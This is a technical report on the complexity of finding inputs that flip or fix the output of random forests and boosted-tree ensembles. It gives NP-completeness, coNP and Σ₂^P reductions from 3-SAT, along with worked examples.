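# Finding inputs that change or fix the output of a tree ensemble: hardness results and path-based methods

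## Tree ensembles, paths and the questions asked of them

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. A random forest takes a majority vote among its trees. A boosted-tree model, such as one built with XGBoost, adds up a number from each tree and compares the total with a threshold. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) lists medical diagnosis, genomics, ecology and crime prediction among the uses of random forests.

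People who depend on a tree ensemble tend to ask what is the smallest change to the input that would change a particular output, and which parts of the input, if left as they are, guarantee that output whatever happens to the rest. Both answers are useful to a rejected loan applicant, and to an engineer who wants to know how little a spammer must alter a message to get it past a filter. With one decision tree, a computer finds the smallest change almost at once. With an ensemble, the same problem is NP-complete because the trees share features, even when every input value is a yes or no. NP-complete means roughly that no method is likely to be fast on every model.

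### Trees, paths and votes

A Boolean feature takes the value 0 or 1, so n features give 2^n possible inputs. In a decision tree over Boolean features, each internal node tests one feature and has one branch for 0 and another for 1. Each leaf carries an output, here "yes" or "no". An input follows a path from the root, taking the branch that matches its value at each node, and the leaf it reaches gives the output.

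A path is the sequence of tests from the root of a tree to one leaf. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, require that no path test the same feature twice. This does not limit what a tree can compute, since a second test of the same feature could only go one way. A path fixes the values of the features it tests and leaves the others free, so a path with three tests over ten binary features covers 2^7 = 128 inputs. Every input follows exactly one path in each tree.

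In a majority vote, the rule Audemard and colleagues use, the ensemble outputs yes if more than half of its trees do. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, count a tie as yes, while Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, break ties by a fixed order of the classes. These rules agree when there are two outputs and an odd number of trees. In a weighted sum, each leaf carries a number instead of a label. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, add the numbers at the leaves that an input reaches, and the ensemble outputs yes if the total is above zero. A majority vote is the special case in which every yes-leaf carries +1 and every no-leaf carries −1.

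A small example has four Boolean features, a, b, c and d, and three trees.

- Tree 1 tests a and, if a is 1, tests b. It votes yes on "a and b".
- Tree 2 tests b and, if b is 1, tests c. It votes yes on "b and not c".
- Tree 3 tests c and, if c is 1, tests d. It votes yes on "c and d".

The majority decides, so a yes needs two votes. The input of interest is 0000, where all four features are 0.

| Input (a b c d) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Ensemble |
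|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | no | no | no | no |
| 0100 | no | yes | no | no |
| 1100 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1110 | yes | no | no | no |
| 0011 | no | no | yes | no |
| 1111 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Each tree has a single yes-path, and the ensemble outputs yes only if an input follows two of these paths. Paths from different trees match if they agree on every feature they share, so that one input can follow them all. The yes-paths of Trees 1 and 2 share b and agree on it, so they match, and together they require a = 1, b = 1, c = 0. The yes-paths of Trees 1 and 3 also match, because they share no feature. Those of Trees 2 and 3 do not match, because Tree 2 requires c = 0 and Tree 3 requires c = 1, so no input can follow both. The ensemble therefore outputs yes on only three of the sixteen inputs: 1100, 1101 and 1111.

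A choice of one leaf from every tree is a leaf tuple, and it is feasible if a single input can follow the paths to all of those leaves. The example has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 leaf tuples. Twelve are feasible, and only two of these contain two yes-leaves. Since the leaf tuple determines the output, a program can search feasible tuples instead of individual inputs, but this helps little in a large model. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8^100 leaf tuples, about 2 × 10^90.

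The output depends on leaf values as well as paths. If the ensemble used a weighted sum and the yes-leaf of Tree 3 carried +3, with all other leaves still at +1 or −1, the total for input 0011 would be −1 − 1 + 3 = 1, and Tree 3 would outweigh the other two.

### Numerical and categorical features

Tree learners split numeric features, such as age, weight and income, with thresholds like "age below 30". A threshold test has two outcomes, so it can serve as a Boolean feature. The encoding in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) has one Boolean variable for each test of the form "feature below c".

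Tests on the same number depend on each other, however. Anyone under 30 is also under 50. Kantchelian and colleagues handle this by sorting the thresholds of a feature, τ1 < τ2 < … < τK, and writing p_i = 1 when the value lies below τ_i. They then add the ordering constraints

p1 ≤ p2 ≤ … ≤ pK.

Only K + 1 of the 2^K ways to set these K variables are possible, one for each interval the thresholds create. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) uses the same chain with the inequalities reversed, because its variables equal 1 above a threshold rather than below it. A feature that is already Boolean needs no ordering, since every threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same test.

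Ordering constraints can make two paths incompatible even when they agree on every test they share. Suppose that a in the example means "age below 30" and c means "age below 50", so a = 1 forces c = 1. The yes-paths of Tree 1 and Tree 2 agree on b, the only test they share, but the first needs a = 1 and the second needs c = 0, so no input can now follow both. The only remaining yes-input is 1111, and the smallest change from 0000 grows from two tests to four. Counting tests also overstates the change, because moving from age 55 to age 25 alters two tests but only one attribute. Kantchelian and colleagues correct for this by weighting the tests so that the weighted total equals the distance in the original features.

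Categorical features are handled similarly. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, replace a feature with C categories by C Boolean features and require that exactly one of them be 1. Changing the category then flips two Boolean features. The plain Boolean case is a special case of the numerical one, so a problem proved hard for Boolean features is also hard for ensembles with thresholds.

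### Three formal questions

Write F for the ensemble and x for a given input. Three questions about them recur in the literature.

- **Reaching an output.** Given F and an output y, is there any input x′ with F(x′) = y?
- **Minimum change.** Given F, x and a whole number d (a count, unrelated to the feature d of the example), is there an input x′ that differs from x in at most d features and has F(x′) ≠ F(x)?
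- **Fixing an output.** Given F, x and a set S of features, does every input that agrees with x on S get the output F(x)?

A flipping input is an input whose output differs from that of x. In the example, the answer to the minimum change problem for 0000 is no at d = 1, because a single change produces at most one yes-vote. At d = 2 the answer is yes, and 1100 is the closest flipping input. When d is the total number of features, the answer is yes exactly when a flipping input exists.

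The yes/no question is nearly as hard as finding the closest flipping input. Anyone who can answer it can try d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first yes gives the smallest distance. Conversely, Barceló and colleagues point out that if the yes/no question is hard, finding the minimum is hard too. The choice of distance matters less here than for numerical data. Kantchelian and colleagues note that on 0/1 features, the sum of absolute differences and the Euclidean distance both rank inputs by the number of changed features. The largest single change is useless as a measure on such features because it equals 1 for every flipping input.

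A set of features that fixes the output is a sufficient reason. In the example, if a stays at 0, Tree 1 must vote no. Trees 2 and 3 cannot both vote yes, because they need opposite values of c, so the output stays no. If b stays at 0, Trees 1 and 2 both vote no, so the majority is no. Holding both c and d at 0 does not fix the output, because the input 1100 also has both at 0 and its output is yes. In general, a set fails to fix the output exactly when some input that flips the output leaves every feature in the set unchanged.

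Papers differ on whether a sufficient reason must be minimal. Barceló and colleagues, like Bassan and colleagues, call any fixing set a sufficient reason, even the whole input. Audemard and colleagues reserve the term for fixing sets from which no feature can be removed without losing this property. The set {a, c} is therefore a sufficient reason only in the wider sense, while {a} and {b} are minimal sufficient reasons.

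The two one-feature reasons, {a} and {b}, work differently. With b at 0, checking each tree separately shows that two are certain to vote no. With a at 0, only Tree 1 is certain to vote no, so proving the majority vote requires considering Trees 2 and 3 together. Audemard and colleagues define a weaker notion, the majoritary reason, which is a set of features that forces the votes of more than half the trees, each considered separately, and stops doing so if any feature is removed. In the example, {b} is a majoritary reason but {a} is not. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) calls the same notion a "majority explanation" and uses a program that counts the trees that still agree with the original output.

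### One search, two motives

Security researchers call an input that flips the output "adversarial", while researchers on explanation call it "counterfactual". Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada observe that the two searches are formally the same problem with different motivations. An attacker wants a small change because it is hard to detect, while someone who wants an explanation prefers one because changes take effort. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of $30,000 learns that $45,000 would have been enough. Kantchelian and colleagues call the search "evasion" and write about spammers who look for easy edits to their content.

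The motive for a search does affect its side conditions. A counterfactual is of little use to a person who cannot act on it. For example, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada took a single tree that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year and looked for the closest input that would flip the prediction for a 25-year-old man below that line. The first answer changed his race, native country and capital losses. After they forbade changes to race, native country and sex, the answer changed his education, marital status and weekly working hours. Conditions like these limit which inputs the search may return, and an attacker can face conditions of the same form.

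The search also appears outside both fields. *Free Lunch in the Forest* is about removing trees from a boosted ensemble without changing its outputs, and one step of the method is a search that closely resembles counterfactual search and evasion. A result about one version of the search therefore often applies to the others, though differences in vocabulary hide this. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, complain that the literature is split between communities that use different terms and formal definitions.

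### Why one tree is easy

For a single tree, an algorithm can find the closest flipping input by checking each leaf that has the wanted output. For each of these leaves, it counts the features on the path whose required value differs from the value in x. It then picks the leaf with the smallest count and changes only the features counted for that leaf.

The method is exact because every input ends at exactly one leaf. To reach a given leaf, an input must satisfy every test on the path, so x needs to be changed wherever it fails a test and nowhere else. The smallest count over the wanted leaves is therefore the smallest over all inputs with the wanted output, and the work is at most the number of leaves times the length of the longest path. Barceló and colleagues do the same computation from the bottom up. A leaf gets the value 0 if its output differs from that of x, and infinity otherwise.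 An internal node gets the smaller of two numbers: the value of the child on the branch that x takes, and one plus the value of the other child. The value at the root is the minimum number of changes.

Numerical features add little computation because the path to a leaf confines each feature to an interval. If a value lies outside its interval, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada move it to the nearest endpoint. In their 2021 experiments on six datasets, using ordinary trees that test one feature at a time, the exact search averaged at most about 140 milliseconds per input.

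Checking whether a set fixes the output of one tree is just as simple. It involves discarding the leaves whose paths contradict the held values and checking whether all the remaining leaves carry the same output. But Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for one tree.

Applied to each tree of the example separately, the leaf walk gives the fewest changes that turn a no-vote at 0000 into a yes-vote. Tree 1 needs two changes, Tree 2 needs one and Tree 3 needs two. The ensemble needs two yes-votes, but adding the counts for separate trees does not give the count for the ensemble, because a shared feature can reduce the number of changes a combination needs or make the combination impossible. Pairing Tree 2 with either Tree 1 or Tree 3 gives a sum of 3, which is wrong in both cases. Trees 1 and 2 both need b = 1, so one change serves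 both and the pair needs only two changes. Trees 2 and 3 cannot both vote yes on any input.

The yes-paths of one tree form a short, complete description of its yes-inputs. But Audemard and colleagues proved in 2021 that some forests cannot be described by a list of feature combinations whose length is polynomial in the size of the forest.

### NP, coNP and reductions

Complexity theory sorts yes/no problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size. The single-tree minimum change problem is in P.

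A problem is in NP if every yes-answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the minimum change problem in an ensemble, the proof is an input that flips the output. To check it, a computer counts the changed features, runs the input through all the trees and compares the new output with the original. Finding such an input may take far longer than checking it.

The fixing question is in coNP, the class of problems whose no-answers have short, checkable proofs. Producing the input 1100 is enough to refute the claim that {c, d} fixes the output at input 0000. Confirming that {a} fixes the output took an argument about a clash between two trees, and nobody knows a kind of argument that is always both short and sufficient for large ensembles.

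A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast method for B also gives a fast method for A. To show that a question about trees is hard, one reduces a known hard problem to it. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this.

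The standard hard problem for such translations is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Take the list

(p or q or r), (not p or q or not r), (not q or r or s).

Setting q and r to true satisfies all three clauses, whatever p and s are. Each clause excludes exactly one of the eight combinations of values for its three variables. The first, for example, excludes only the case in which p, q and r are all false. The eight possible clauses on p, q and r together exclude every assignment, so a list containing all of them has no solution. Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the list. Choosing the values is harder, because a value that satisfies one clause may leave another clause with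 the same variable unsatisfied, just as setting c = 1 gains the vote of Tree 3 but loses that of Tree 2.

Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes a logical formula true, is NP-complete. The version with three literals per clause, 3-SAT, is also NP-complete. Kantchelian and colleagues and Artelt and colleagues both start their hardness proofs for tree ensembles from 3-SAT.

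NP-completeness describes the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm is both correct and fast on every ensemble, but many ensembles may still be easy, including most of those that people train. Right after their 2016 proof, Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledged that the models that common learners produce might be easy to evade in practice. Ten years later, Artelt and colleagues still called for more analysis of average-case performance, arguing that worst-case theory differs greatly from everyday use.

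## Proofs that finding a flipping input is NP-complete

The minimum change problem for tree ensembles is in NP, so proving it NP-hard also proves it NP-complete. Kantchelian and colleagues prove it NP-hard mainly by translating any 3-SAT formula into an ensemble that outputs yes on exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula. Small changes to the translation extend the proof to majority votes and to cases where someone already has a flipping input and wants a closer one.

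### One tree per clause

The reduction turns a formula with m clauses over n variables into a tree ensemble. Each variable becomes a Boolean feature, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn. As soon as a test shows that a literal is true, the path ends in a leaf with value +1. The one path on which all three literals are false ends in a leaf with value −m. The ensemble outputs yes if the sum over all trees is above zero.

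Suppose an input makes k of the m clauses false. Then m − k trees contribute +1 each and k trees contribute −m each, so the total is

(m − k) − km = m − k(m + 1).

The total is m when every clause is true and −1 when exactly one is false. Each further false clause lowers it by m + 1. So the ensemble outputs yes exactly when every clause is true.

The three-clause formula from the introduction to 3-SAT illustrates the construction. Its clauses are (p or q or r), (not p or q or not r) and (not q or r or s), so m = 3 and the falsifying leaves have the value −3.

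- Tree 1 gives −3 when p = 0, q = 0 and r = 0, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives −3 when p = 1, q = 0 and r = 1, and +1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives −3 when q = 1, r = 0 and s = 0, and +1 otherwise.

| Input (p q r s) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| 1010 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 | no |
| 0100 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | no |
| 1000 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | yes |
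| 0110 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | yes |

Ten of the sixteen inputs satisfy this formula and get a yes. In contrast, no input satisfies the formula made of all eight clauses on p, q and r, because each input makes exactly one clause false. This formula becomes eight trees with falsifying leaves of −8, so the total is 7 − 8 = −1 on every input. Each tree returns +1 on seven of the eight inputs, and examining a single tree can't show that the ensemble never outputs yes.

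Because the falsifying leaves carry −m, a single false clause makes the total negative, so an input gets a yes only if it satisfies every clause. If these leaves carried −1 instead, the total with k false clauses would be m − 2k, and any input with fewer than half of the clauses false would get a yes. Such inputs are easy to find, because a random assignment makes a clause on three different variables false with probability 1/8, so at least three quarters of all assignments make fewer than half of the clauses false.

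The translation takes time proportional to the length of the formula, because each clause adds three tests and four leaves. Kantchelian and colleagues state the translation for real-valued features, with tests of the form "feature i is above 0.5".

In this proof, a longer formula produces more trees, but every clause tree still has only four leaves. Limiting tree depth, as is common when training ensembles, therefore does not remove the worst case as long as the limit allows three tests.

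### From a yes-input to a flipping input

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input makes the ensemble output yes. A flipping input is defined relative to a starting input, so extending the proof to flipping inputs requires a starting input on which the ensemble outputs no. We can construct one by choosing any clause, giving its three variables the values that make it false, and setting all other features to 0. (A clause that contains both a variable and its negation is always true, so we can delete it beforehand.) The ensemble outputs no on this input because one clause is false. Another input then flips the output exactly when it satisfies the formula, because those are the inputs on which the ensemble outputs yes.

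Setting d = n in the minimum change problem then allows any number of changes, so the answer is yes exactly when the formula has a solution. The minimum change problem is therefore NP-complete. In the example, 0000 makes the first clause false, and changing p alone gives 1000, which satisfies all three clauses.

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses the same starting input for every formula, with all features set to 1. It adds one new variable and one new clause, which is false only if all variables, including the new one, are 1. The all-ones input is then classified as no, while any solution of the original formula is classified as yes once the new variable is set to 0. So the problem stays hard even if the starting input is always the same. The new clause contains every variable, so it needs one large tree, whereas starting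 from an input that falsifies an existing clause keeps all trees at four leaves.

In these ensembles, the search is hard only when the output must change from no to yes. Changing a yes to a no requires making just one clause false, which takes at most three changes to the satisfying assignment. A program can find the smallest change by checking the m falsifying paths in turn, much as it would check the leaves of a single tree. Changing the sign of every leaf value swaps yes and no, so the search is hard when the target output requires many trees to agree, whichever label that output has.

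### The majority-vote version

In a majority vote, no leaf can carry −m, and no single tree can force the forest to output no. Audemard and colleagues get the same effect by adding m − 1 trees that always vote no, each a single leaf. The other m trees, one per clause, vote yes when their clause is true and no when it is false. The forest has 2m − 1 trees, so a majority is m votes. Only the m clause trees can vote yes, so the forest outputs yes exactly when every clause is true.

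For the three-clause formula, this gives five trees, two of which always vote no. The input 0000 gets two yes-votes, from the trees for the second and third clauses, and three no-votes, so the ensemble outputs no. The input 1000 gets three yes-votes, so the ensemble outputs yes. The number of trees is always odd, so ties cannot occur.

The forest and the formula then compute the same function, so the same argument for flipping inputs applies. It also works for clauses of any length. A clause with w literals becomes a comb-shaped tree with w tests and w + 1 leaves. Each test has a yes-leaf on one side and the rest of the clause on the other. The result extends to boosted trees because a majority vote is a weighted vote with equal weights. Audemard and colleagues conclude that finding even one closest flipping input is NP-hard for random forests and boosted trees.

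Nearly half of the trees in this forest are constant, which looks artificial. They serve only to raise the number of clause trees that must vote yes from a bare majority to all of them. The weighted version needs no constant trees, but it needs leaves of very unequal size. Both methods let the proof encode an "and" over all clauses.

### Earlier hardness results and two-literal terms

Cui, Chen and colleagues published a hardness proof in *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees* (2015), a year before Kantchelian and colleagues. The proof covers additive tree models, which include random forests, AdaBoost with decision trees and gradient boosted trees. The work is motivated by fields such as medical prediction and business intelligence, where a prediction alone does not tell people what to do about it. Optimal action extraction is the search for the lowest-cost change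 to an input that produces the wanted output. In their overview of complexity results, Artelt and colleagues credit Cui and colleagues with proving that this search is NP-hard for additive trees. It is called NP-hard rather than NP-complete because it is an optimization problem, and the class NP contains only yes/no problems.

By the end of the decade, surveys treated the NP-hardness of tree ensembles as settled. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2019) describes the leaf-by-leaf search for a single tree and cites the hardness result for ensembles without proving it again. The 2026 overview also lists a 2025 proof by Bassan and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete for ensembles of free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin. Every decision tree is such a diagram, so the hardness result for tree ensembles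 already implies hardness for ensembles of these diagrams.

Hardness also follows from the DNF version of MAXSAT. MAXSAT is the problem of making as many clauses of a formula true as possible, and the DNF version replaces the clauses with terms, which join literals with "and". Given a set of two-literal terms and a number k, the problem is to decide whether some assignment makes at least k of the terms true. *On the Complexity of Optimization Problems based on Compiled NNF Representations* (2014) records that this problem is NP-complete and uses it as a starting point for its own hardness proofs.

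A term converts to a tree even more directly than a clause does. For example, "b and not c" becomes a tree with two tests and three leaves, where the leaf that makes the term true has the value 1 and the other two have the value 0. If we add a single-leaf tree with the value ½ − k to the trees for all the terms, the total is above zero exactly when at least k terms are true. Finding a yes-input is therefore NP-hard even when no tree has more than three leaves. The three-tree majority vote on a, b, c and d has this form, with k = 2.

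The two kinds of ensemble are hard for somewhat different reasons. With clause trees, the input must reach a good leaf in every tree, and the search has to choose which of three to aim for in each. A tree for a term has only one good leaf, and the hard part is choosing the k trees in which to reach it. If all the terms had to be true, a program could simply check whether any two of them require opposite values of a feature. A trained ensemble can involve both choices at once, since its trees usually have several leaves on each side and only enough of the trees need to agree.

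### When a flipping input is already known

All of these proofs depend on whether a yes-input exists. In practice this is rarely in doubt, because whoever trained the model has examples of both classes and the ensemble classifies most of them correctly. A training example of the other class is therefore usually a flipping input. One could therefore argue that the theorems describe a difficulty that rarely arises, and that only finding a close flipping input could be hard. Artelt and colleagues come close to this position when they suggest looking for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the closest one.

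The objection is correct about whether a flipping input exists, but finding a close one is just as hard, even if it only has to be roughly close. The derivation below is this report's own, not a published theorem. It modifies the ensemble of Kantchelian and colleagues by adding a flipping input that is known but distant.

The construction uses the m clause trees, with their leaves of +1 and −m, and adds K new Boolean features, called switches. It also adds a chain-shaped tree that tests the switches one after another and contributes m² + 1 if all K switches are on and 0 otherwise. The starting input has all switches off and makes at least one clause false, so its output is no.

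The value m² + 1 is just large enough to outweigh everything else in the sum. The clause trees' lowest possible total, reached when all m clauses are false, is m − m(m + 1) = −m². With all switches on, the full sum is therefore at least 1, and the ensemble outputs yes whatever the formula variables are. Turning on all the switches thus always gives a known flipping input, K changes away.

With at least one switch off, the chain tree contributes nothing and only a satisfying assignment gets a yes. This leaves two cases.

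- If the formula has a solution, the starting input can reach it by changing formula variables alone, so the nearest flipping input is at most n changes away.
- If the formula has no solution, every flipping input has all switches on, so the nearest one is exactly K changes away.

For the three-clause example, m = 3 and the chain tree adds 10 when all the switches are on. With K = 9, the starting input has the formula variables at 0000 and all nine switches off, and its total is −1. Turning on all the switches takes nine changes and raises the total to 9. Changing only p in the starting input raises the total to 3. For the eight clauses on p, q and r, the chain tree adds 65 when all the switches are on, and the clause trees always sum to −1. The output is therefore never yes when any switch is off, so the nearest flipping input is K changes away.

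With K = n + 1, deciding whether there is a flipping input within n changes is the same as deciding whether the formula has a solution. The minimum change problem is therefore NP-complete even when a flipping input is already known. A larger K shows that approximating the minimum is also hard. Suppose a fast algorithm always returned a flipping input at most ten times as far away as the nearest one, and let K = 10n + 1. If the formula had a solution, the algorithm would have to return an input within 10n changes. That is too few to turn on all the switches, so the input's formula variables would satisfy the formula, and the algorithm would solve 3-SAT.

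The number ten is arbitrary. K can be any fixed power of n, because the chain tree has only K + 1 leaves and the ensemble stays of polynomial size. If K = n^t, the two cases differ by a factor of n^(t−1), while the total number of features is n + n^t. For large t, the factor comes close to the number of features. On Boolean features it cannot be much larger, since any flipping input changes at least one feature and at most all of them. Therefore, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a much better result than the training example already provides.

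The chain tree is K tests deep, and someone might suspect that the result depends on that one unusual tree. A version with small trees gives the same kind of gap. Let each clause tree contribute 0 if its clause is true and −1 if it is false, and add a single leaf worth ½. Replace the chain by mK separate switches, each with its own two-leaf tree that contributes 1/K when the switch is on and 0 when it is off. With k false clauses and j switches on, the total is

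½ − k + j/K.

Together, the mK switches add m to the total, which outweighs any number of false clauses, so a flipping input is still known in advance. If the formula has a solution, at most n changes are enough to flip the output. If it has none, k is at least 1 for every setting of the formula variables, and the total is positive only when j exceeds K/2. Each tree in this ensemble has at most four leaves.

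### Approximation with a combined objective

Some methods do not insist that the output change. They give every input a score that adds the error of the prediction to the cost of the change, and look for the input with the lowest score. Artelt and Hammer build their survey on this formulation. If h(x′) is the numerical output of the model for a candidate x′, and y is the output the user wants, the score with squared error is

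(h(x′) − y)² + λ · cost(x, x′),

where λ sets how much the cost counts. Every input has a score, so an algorithm can always return something, and one can ask how far its answer is from the best. An algorithm has approximation factor R if its score is never more than R times the lowest possible score.

Artelt and colleagues proved in 2026 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for additive tree models on Boolean features can guarantee an approximation factor of 2^p(n) for any polynomial p, where n here counts the nodes of all the trees. They proved the same for neural networks with one hidden layer and for nearest-neighbour models. The only earlier inapproximability result they found was a 2018 proof about minimum change in neural networks, in which the excluded factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

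The proof uses clause trees again, with different leaf values and an average in place of a sum. A clause tree gives 0 if its clause is true and mM if it is false, where M is a very large number. The average over the m trees is then M times the number of false clauses, so the output is either 0 or at least M. The starting input is all zeros, the wanted output is 0, and λ is 1. Let C be the highest possible cost of a change, for example the number of features if the cost counts changed features. Artelt and colleagues set

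M = √(C · 2^p(n)) + 1.

If the formula has a solution, that solution has no error and a score of at most C, so the lowest score is also at most C. An approximation algorithm with factor 2^p(n) must then return an input with a score of at most 2^p(n) · C, which equals (M − 1)². Any input that makes a clause false has a squared error of at least M², which is above this limit. The returned input must therefore satisfy the formula, so the algorithm solves 3-SAT.

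For example, C is 4 for the three-clause formula with four features. To rule out an approximation factor of 1,024, M has to be √4,096 + 1 = 65, so the falsifying leaves have the value 3 × 65 = 195. The input 0000 makes one clause false, so the average is 65 and the squared error is 4,225. An algorithm with factor 1,024 must return an input with a value of at most 1,024 × 4 = 4,096, so it cannot return 0000 or any other input that makes a clause false.

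The enormous factor comes from the error term. The cost never exceeds C, while one false clause produces an error of M². For an ensemble with 10,000 nodes and p(n) = n, M would have about 1,500 decimal digits, and no trained model has leaf values that large. However, rescaling can move the extreme value out of the leaves. Dividing all leaf values by M and setting λ, the weight on cost, to 1/M² divides every score by M², so the ratios between scores stay the same. The leaves are then 0 and m, and the extreme value is the tiny λ.

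How much this adds to the hardness of minimum change depends on the guarantee wanted. Artelt and colleagues point out that minimizing the score with a small enough λ solves the minimum change problem, because any error then outweighs every difference in cost. This holds for the exact minimum, but an approximation factor on the sum of error and cost does not carry over directly to the distance. For distance alone, the 2016 reduction already excludes every factor if no flipping input is known, because an algorithm that returned any flipping input whenever one exists would solve 3-SAT. If one is known and the features are Boolean, the factor can never exceed the number of features, so an exponential lower bound is impossible. The 2026 theorem covers the case between these two, in which an algorithm may return an input that misses the wanted output, but the score counts the miss as error.

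Artelt and colleagues conclude that users of evolutionary search, a popular way to look for counterfactuals when features are categorical, cannot expect a closest counterfactual or even a good approximation. The theorem does imply that neither is guaranteed, but the same paper cites work in which heuristic explanations were often useful.

The theorem assumes Boolean inputs, and Artelt and colleagues describe continuous features as largely unexplored. The type of feature can change the problem's complexity. Their overview lists a 2025 result that, for nearest-neighbour models, finding the closest counterfactual takes polynomial time on continuous features with Euclidean distance but is NP-complete on binary features.

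Allowing continuous features looks much less likely to avoid the hardness result for tree ensembles. A tree that tests whether a feature is above 0.5 gives the same output for every value on the same side of 0.5. If a real-valued input x′ has output 0, setting each feature to 1 if it is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise gives a satisfying assignment. The 2026 proof then still works, provided that the cost function assigns no larger value to changing features from 0 to 1 than it did in the Boolean case.

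The switch construction gives a stronger result on continuous features. Each formula variable starts a tiny distance ε from its threshold, and a single switch starts a full unit from its threshold. Turning on the switch still guarantees a yes, at a distance of about 1. If the formula has a solution, there is a flipping input within a total distance of about nε. If it has no solution, no flipping input is nearer than the one that turns on the switch. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the ratio between the two distances has no limit, even though a flipping input is known from the start. An algorithm with a useful guarantee for continuous features would therefore need a further assumption, such as that inputs do not lie extremely close to the trees' thresholds. The 2026 paper leaves open which such assumptions would be enough.

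## Proofs about fixing, certifying and counting outputs

Checking whether a set of features fixes the output is in coNP, because one input that keeps those features' values but changes the output refutes the claim. Proving the claim means ruling out such a change for all 2^k settings of the k free binary features. Bassan and colleagues prove that this check is coNP-complete for tree ensembles, under both majority and weighted voting.

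The clause trees that encode 3-SAT show why it is hard to check whether a set of features fixes the output. If the starting input makes one clause of the formula false, the ensemble outputs "no". Holding no features fixes that output exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast check would recognise every unsatisfiable formula. Bassan and colleagues use the dual argument, which starts from the problem of whether a DNF formula (terms joined by "or") is true on every input. Each term becomes a tree, and the constant trees of the majority-vote reduction vote yes instead of no, so a single true term is enough for a majority.

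Security work needs a guarantee that no flipping input lies within d changes of x, whichever features change. Certifying this means proving that the answer to the minimum change problem is no, so it is coNP-complete too. With n features, the guarantee holds exactly when every set of n − d features fixes the output. For the three-tree example at 0000 with d = 1, each of the four sets of three features contains a or b, so each fixes the output. At d = 2, the set {c, d} does not fix the output, because 1100 flips it. With 100 features and d = 5 there are about 75 million sets, so testing them one by one is slow even for a single tree, where each test is fast. The leaf walk avoids testing every set for a single tree. For tree ensembles, some true guarantees have no short proof unless NP equals coNP.

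### Minimal and smallest fixing sets

To confirm that a fixing set S is minimal, it is enough to test removing each feature on its own, because adding features to a fixing set never stops it from fixing the output. A feature is needed if some flipping input agrees with x on the rest of S. One such input for each feature in S is a short proof of minimality, but there is generally no short proof that S fixes the output in the first place.

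The class D^P contains problems that combine an NP condition with a coNP condition in this way. Its standard complete problem is to decide, given two formulas A and B, whether A has a solution and B has none. In 2021, Izza and Marques-Silva translated DNF formulas into random forests to prove that recognising a minimal sufficient reason of a random forest is D^P-complete.

Another proof uses clause trees. We add a feature s, extend every clause of A with "or s", and extend every clause of B with "or not s". When s = 1, the clauses from A are all true, so the ensemble outputs yes exactly when the input satisfies B. When s = 0, the clauses from B are all true, so only A matters. We start from an input with s = 1 that makes a clause of B false, so the output is no. The set {s} fixes this output exactly when B has no solution. If B has no solution, the empty set fails to fix the output exactly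 when A has one. So {s} is a minimal sufficient reason exactly when A has a solution and B has none.

Finding a minimal sufficient reason takes at most n fixing checks. A program starts with the whole input, drops each feature in turn, and restores it if the remaining set no longer fixes the output. At 0000 in the example, trying a, b, c, d in that order leaves {b}, and trying b first leaves {a}. The procedure is fast on a single tree because every check is fast, but on an ensemble each check is a coNP-complete problem.

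This procedure may not find a smallest set, and finding one is NP-complete even for a single tree. For an ensemble, deciding whether a fixing set of at most d features exists is in Σ₂^P. This class contains problems that ask whether there is a choice for which every possible reply satisfies a quickly checkable condition. Here the choice is a set of features, and a reply assigns values to the others. Complexity theorists widely believe that Σ₂^P is larger than both NP and coNP.

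Bassan and colleagues state that the problem is Σ₂^P-complete, and they report a gap in two earlier proofs, one by Huang and co-authors for DNF formulas (2021) and one by Audemard and co-authors for random forests (2022). Both proofs reduce from the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses contains k that cannot all be true together. Each clause gets a switch that is on in the starting input, and turning the switch off makes the clause true. The ensemble outputs yes when at least one clause is false, so keeping the switches on for a contradictory group of clauses fixes the output at yes. Both proofs rely on the assumption that a smallest fixing set contains only switches.

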